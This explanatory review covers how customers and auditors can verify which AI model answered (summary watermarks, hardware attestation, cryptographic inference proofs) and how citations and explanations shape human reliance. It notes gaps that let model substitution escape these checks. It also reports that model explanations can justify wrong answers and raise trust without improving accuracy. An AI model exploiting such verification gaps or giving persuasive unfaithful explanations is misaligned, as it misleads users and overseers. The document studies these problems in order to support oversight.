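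The researchers tested four open models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. With the false-alarm rate set at 1%, SUMMARK on average detected 99.9% of substitutions on maths questions, 97.5% on general questions and 100% on programming tasks. The lowest detection rate for any pair of models was 87.4%. Unlike API-TAIL, SUMMARK can test a single response.

The auditor needs access to every model once, during setup, and afterwards needs only the summary and the secret key. The provider has to agree to this and use the add-on. The test covers only the summary, so if one process writes the summary and another writes the answer, the marked words provide no evidence about which model gave the manager the date. The marked words also don't show that the summary describes how the model arrived at the date.

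### Attestation by the hardware

Hardware can provide direct evidence of what a server is running. A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that even the server's operator can't read or alter. The chip computes hashes of the software loaded there and signs them with a key from its manufacturer. If the hashes cover the model's weights, a customer can check the model before sending a request by comparing the signed hashes with the expected ones.

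Confidential computing slows a busy server only slightly. Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an Nvidia H100 and lost 15% of throughput with one request at a time, but under 3% with 64 at once. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a loss on the newer B200 of 1% to 3% with a well-configured system and 30% to 40% with standard software. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, but *EnclaveX* (2026) also found that the penalty on an H200 shrinks as batches and inputs grow.

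The customer now has to trust the chip maker, including its root keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to attacks that read secrets from physical side effects (Song, 2026, *FlashProve-Next*). The evidence can also be incomplete when a model runs on several processors. According to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), a customer renting part of an Nvidia B300 system can verify the state of the main processor and the graphics processors, but can't yet verify the software that manages the connections between them.

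Someone also has to establish which hash belongs to which model. Anyone can compute an open model's hash from its published weights, but customers of a closed model have to rely on what the provider tells them. A hash is still useful to an explanation layer even if the customer can't confirm which model it belongs to. If the hash in December matches the one from June, when the company calibrated its filter, the weights haven't changed, even if the provider has renamed the model.

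### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights *W* without listing them. For prompt *x* and random seed *r*, it then proves that the answer is

*y* = *F*(*W*, *x*, *r*),

where *F* is the model's exact computation. The customer can check the proof without having the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced one such system, FlashProve, on 2 November. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes another and compares the two. Most of these figures are from Solberg, while the slowdown for FlashProve is from Song:

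| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16 billion |
| Proving time, relative to running the model | 41 to 50 times | 71 to 93 times |
| Size of a proof | About 141 MB for 4,096 tokens | About 19 MB per request |
| What a proof covers | Every token of the reply | One token by default |
| Hides the weights | No | Yes |
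| Same top token as the ordinary model | 86% of positions | 91% to 93% of positions |

The slowdowns aren't directly comparable because their baselines differ. Sable's is measured against the same computation on the same kind of processor, while FlashProve's compares its proving time with the time an optimised eight-processor server takes to read a prompt.

A Sable proof for a request of 4,096 tokens costs about 6.4 cents and takes 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor. Sending that many tokens to GPT-6.1 Sol costs less than one cent. A company could afford a proof for a disputed decision but would probably not want one for every question about a contract. Sable also suits only open models, because a provider that issued about 20,000 proofs would leak the model's weights.

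Both systems also replace the model with a version that uses only integers, because a proof needs exact arithmetic (last row of the table). The provider has to serve that version for the proof to cover the customer's answer. Solberg measured only a small loss of accuracy on two other Qwen models, at most 1.7 percentage points on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. But a filter calibrated on the ordinary model would have to be recalibrated for the integer version.

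Song proposes proving randomly chosen parts of the ordinary computation instead, with an allowance for rounding. This limits how much of the computation can be wrong but doesn't verify all of it. A proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds. Revealing selected parts of a recorded computation for checking, without a full proof, is far faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports committing to the whole record in 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof on Llama-2-7B with an older system.

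With proofs, the customer still has to trust that standard cryptographic assumptions hold and that the software is correct. A computer has checked the mathematics of FlashProve's protocol, but the developers have only tested the programs that carry it out. As with attestation, the customer also has to trust a closed model's provider about which model the commitment represents.

### What deeper access would add

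A proof or an attestation establishes which computation ran, but not why it gave a particular answer. Even if either one shows that GPT-6.1 Sol returned the contract's end date, the model could have copied the date or calculated it.

An explanation from the provider doesn't verify which model answered. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) prove in *The Bouncer Problem* that a single explanation from a remote service cannot establish the true reasons for its decision. People who demand an explanation of an automated decision under EU law usually receive only one, so they can check whether it fits their own case but not whether the same reasons govern other cases.

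Le Merrer and Trédan contrast this with a developer who examines a model in-house and can query it without limit. An outside auditor with similar access could do much of what a layer can't. The auditor could use the weights, the full context and the seed to rerun a logged request and compare the results, allowing for rounding. Routing logs would show which requests went to another model. The auditor could also test the exact model that answered with the email removed or changed, read the log-probabilities that the API withholds, and compute gradients. These experiments would give much better evidence of what the answer depended on, though several sources could still substitute for one another.

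Inspecting a model's weights one day doesn't show which model runs the next. SUMMARK gives the auditor the models during setup and only the public output afterwards. The same two-stage design would work with stronger evidence than public output. An auditor could examine a closed model once, test how faithfully it cites its sources, and publish the hash of its weights. Attestation or a proof could then tie each later answer to those weights. The customer would have to trust the auditor about the tests and the hash, but would no longer have to rely on the model name in the log.

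## How sources and explanations affect people's trust

The manager still has to decide whether to act on the contract's end date, however carefully a layer checks the answer. In research on such decisions, "reliance" means a person following an answer, not a model using a source. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2024) describe appropriate reliance as following a recommendation if and only if it is correct. Trust is an attitude, usually measured with a rating scale, and it can rise without any improvement in people's decisions.

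These invented counts show how. Two groups of managers each see 100 answers, of which 60 are right and 40 are wrong:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust rating, out of 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Right answers accepted, out of 60 | 40 | 50 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 40 | 15 | 25 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 65 | 65 |

The explanations lead people to accept ten more right answers and ten more wrong ones. A vendor that measured only trust or acceptance would report a success. If acting on a wrong date is worse than ignoring a right one, the explanations have done harm.

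Decision accuracy can also be misleading. If a model is right 95% of the time, anything that persuades people to accept all its answers will make them right 95% of the time, even if they never notice an error. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) points out that earlier studies had found gains from explanations only where the AI alone did better than both the person and the best team. People in those studies would have done even better if they had always followed the AI.

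### An experiment with sources and explanations

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 US adults eight factual questions each, with answers from a fictional AI called Theta. Theta was right half the time, though participants didn't know this. Its answer came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. The explanation was a paragraph of supporting details, with no claim to describe how the model had reached its answer. The table shows how often participants agreed with Theta, and the accuracy that follows from this:

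| Shown with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations raised participants' agreement with right answers by 11 percentage points and with wrong ones by about 5. Sources raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. Participants were most accurate overall when they saw sources alone, but they still did barely better than chance. The researchers deliberately chose hard questions, keeping only those that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. This probably explains why participants who saw an answer without sources or an explanation agreed with it more often when it was wrong than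 when it was right.

The best display depends on how often the model is right. If the same rates of agreement held for a model that is right 90% of the time, participants would be right 69% of the time with sources alone, 72% with explanations alone and 74% with both. Participants would be right more often with both than with sources alone once the model was right more than about 57% of the time. So a company that wants the highest average accuracy might choose a different display from one that wants its staff to catch errors. The rates of agreement could change with a better model, which the experiment didn't test.

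Participants in Kim and colleagues' study also agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanations visibly contradicted themselves. They agreed with 70% of the wrong answers that had contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers were contradictory. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. The contradictions arose by themselves rather than being assigned at random, so those three questions may have differed from the other nine in other ways.

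### Trust ratings and votes

Two other studies measured people's opinions of answers rather than their decisions. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each reply from 1 to 10. Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five citations was small enough to be due to chance.

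Even the valid citations in this study were post-rationalizations, because software searched Google for the finished answer and attached the top results. Some participants instead saw random links taken from other people's questions. In a regression that adjusted for demographics, citations raised trust by 0.39 points, but making them random lowered it by 0.27, which leaves random citations about 0.13 points above no citations. Ding and colleagues' claim that even random citations increased trust is shaky, because their direct comparison covers only random citations that participants had checked, and trust in those answers averaged 7.55, slightly below the figure for no citations. The main comparison also treats 3,040 ratings from 303 people as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

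Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, analysed 12,652 votes from a website where users put a question to two anonymous models with web search and pick the better response. They used a Bradley-Terry model, which in this case has the form

log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + β · (difference in a feature, such as the number of citations).

Users tended to prefer responses with more citations (β = 0.209, where a positive β means that users tend to prefer the response with more of a given feature). In about 800 conversations, a language model also classified each cited page as supporting its claim, contradicting it or being irrelevant to it. Users tended to prefer responses with more supporting citations (β = 0.29) and those with more irrelevant ones (β = 0.27), while contradicting citations had no clear effect.

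Users thus seemed to reward irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. Part of this similarity may come from the judge. Such judges tend to label supporting citations as irrelevant, and if this one often did so, the two groups would be mixed and their coefficients would move closer. The votes also can't show that adding citations makes people prefer a response, since responses with many citations may be better in other ways. A vote doesn't show whether the user believed the response or whether the response was correct.

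### How often people open sources

Most people don't open citations, at least when doing so means leaving the page. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 students judged the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems but rarely used the references, and their satisfaction mostly stayed above 4 out of 5. People opened the evidence much more often in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), an experiment in which 208 people assessed an AI's verdicts on eight claims and could open two evidence documents in the same window.

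| Study | Ways to check | How often people used them |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Hovering over a number to see the web address | 9.8% of answers with citations |
| Ouyang and Narechania | Hovering over or clicking a reference | About 22% (hover) and 12% (click) for ChatGPT, the most used |
| Kim and colleagues | Clicking a link | 26% of answers with sources |
| Warren and colleagues | Opening a document in the same window | 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim |

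These figures measure different things, so only the large gap between the last row and the others is meaningful. Individuals can also differ greatly from the average. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source, while 45 clicked on one every time they could.

In Ding and colleagues' study, participants who checked a citation trusted the answer less. They may have checked because they already had doubts, or the address they saw may have lowered their trust. Seeing a random link didn't noticeably lower their trust in the chatbot's later answers.

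Opening a source also doesn't guarantee a good decision. When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked on a source got the right answer only 37% of the time, even though the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Those who had sources but didn't click got it right 24% of the time.

### When checking is worth the effort

Fok (2023) argues in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let a person verify the AI's answer, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) describes following an AI as partly a strategic choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking the answer against the benefit of doing so.

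A simple inequality captures the idea. Suppose an answer is wrong with probability *p*, acting on a wrong answer costs *L*, and a check catches a share *q* of the errors. Then checking is worth its cost *c* if

*c* < *p* · *q* · *L*.

Checking the assistant's answer also has to take less effort than doing the task without the AI, or the manager might as well read the contract. If 5% of the assistant's dates are wrong, a check catches 80% of the errors and a wrong date leads to two hours of extra work, then checking a date saves an average of 4.8 minutes and is worth doing only if it takes less time than that. Reading two highlighted passages might take one minute, so it would be worthwhile, but a link to the whole file would be of little use because finding the passages might take half an hour.

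If the model improves and gets only 1% of its dates wrong, the limit falls to just under a minute. People then have good reason to skip all but the quickest checks, so a layer that makes checking easy may matter more as models get better.

An explanation can make an answer easier to check, but it can also change how many errors the check catches or how likely the manager thinks an error is. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) similarly distinguishes cues that reduce the effort of verification from cues that make an answer seem more authoritative. A fluent paragraph about the contract could convince the manager that the date is right without making it any easier to check.

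The 2022 experiments fit the argument well. When the task was harder, people who were given explanations used them more, and they accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's prediction. When the explanations were harder to understand, people used them less and accepted more wrong answers. A bonus for correct work also reduced overreliance, the acceptance of wrong answers.

Warren and colleagues' results also fit, since people read much more of the evidence when it was close at hand. Explanations that pointed to specific passages in the documents reduced reading. Of the participants without an explanation, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with explanations. Yet the groups with explanations were not detectably more likely to use a wrong verdict. But participants could always choose to "do more research" without penalty, which probably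 made it easier to reject the AI than it would be at work.

### Passages compared with explanations

The most direct test comes from Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*. They had 162 crowdworkers check 15 facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from news articles about science, and made about 30% of the facts wrong. One group checked them against the full article, another against the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third against an explanation written by a language model:

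| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per judgment | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Trust in the AI, out of 7 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The differences in accuracy were small enough to be due to chance. But judging by the averages, people accepted about 26% of the wrong answers with the full article, 19% with the paragraphs and 60% with the explanation. Like the invented managers, people with explanations trusted the AI more and accepted more of its answers, both right and wrong, with no gain in accuracy.

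Making answers faster to check is therefore not enough to help people catch errors. The explanations took the least time to read but led people to miss the most errors, because they often gave reasons for a wrong answer instead of evidence people could use to test it. The experiment also put explanations at a particular disadvantage, because the researchers prompted the model to justify every answer, even the wrong ones, but told participants that a different AI would check whether the answer was correct. Explanations from a model that had actually looked for errors might have done better.

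For answers that combined several pieces of information, however, people were most accurate with the full article, though its lead over the paragraphs could be due to chance. The contract question also combines several pieces, so passages that leave out the amendment could mislead the manager. Irons and colleagues excluded articles for which people hadn't used the supporting material, so the results show how well people check answers but not whether they would choose to check them.

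### Physicians and misleading citations

Professionals make similar mistakes. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After giving their own answer, they saw one from a system called CORA along with the passages it cited. They had to judge whether each passage supported CORA's answer before they could keep or change their own.

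Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The study had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations, so it can't show how much the citations contributed. Some of the gain may also come from thinking about the question again.

The average also conceals a serious problem, which appears only in cases where the physician and CORA disagreed and one of them was right:

| Physician's view of the citations | Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to the right answer | Physician right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer |
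|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supports CORA's answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians who thought the citations supported a wrong answer gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases. These numbers are small, and the physicians rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who already found the wrong answer convincing may have been more likely to see support for it, so the citations may not have caused the change of mind. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that the result is observational.

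The result still shows that making people look at sources has limits. The physicians checked the sources, where the model had highlighted relevant sentences, but in these cases they missed the error. Chanda and colleagues suggest that physicians couldn't reliably tell a passage on the right topic from one that established the answer. They recommend testing displays that show this difference and warn the reader when the search found little. *VArify* (2026), which presents a verification tool for food science, cites an earlier finding that even experts in knowledge graphs trusted wrong outputs too much when the outputs came with helpful-looking visualizations.

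Fok's argument fits these results better than the simpler idea that people need quicker ways to check, but it doesn't explain everything. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who had sources but didn't click on them rejected wrong answers slightly more often than people who had no sources (24% compared with 19.5%). The web addresses alone may have prompted some people to think harder, or the people who didn't click may have differed from the rest.

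### Explanations for debugging, appeals and learning

The cost argument is about a person deciding whether to accept a single answer, but an engineer may already know that the answer is wrong and want to find out what to fix. Some evidence suggests that explanations help with this. One of Warren and colleagues' participants wrote that "by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic". In the study by Mayne and colleagues, a model's self-explanations also helped other models, rather than people, predict its answers to similar cases. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues tested this kind of measure with people in 2020. They concluded that neither how well people predict an AI's decisions nor how they rate its explanations reliably shows how well they decide with its help.

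When an automated system refuses someone credit, they may have no way to check the decision, because the lender has the data and the model. An explanation can still reveal that the lender used the wrong income or someone else's debts, which gives the applicant grounds for an appeal. This is a good reason for the duty to explain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, but it is a legal argument, and none of these experiments measured whether explanations help people win appeals.

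Explanations may also teach people to do the task better themselves. Warren and colleagues cite a 2025 study, also led by Buçinca, that found explanations written to anticipate people's misconceptions can improve their decision-making skills. An experiment that scores only whether people accepted the right answers that day wouldn't measure this kind of benefit.

A sound argument is enough for checking an answer, but the engineer and the refused applicant need a faithful explanation, and an unfaithful one is worse for them than none. Readers don't always distinguish a sound argument from a faithful explanation. When Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT, nine took its explanations as at least partly faithful accounts of how it reached its answers. One said that a citation implied that the information "came from this source".
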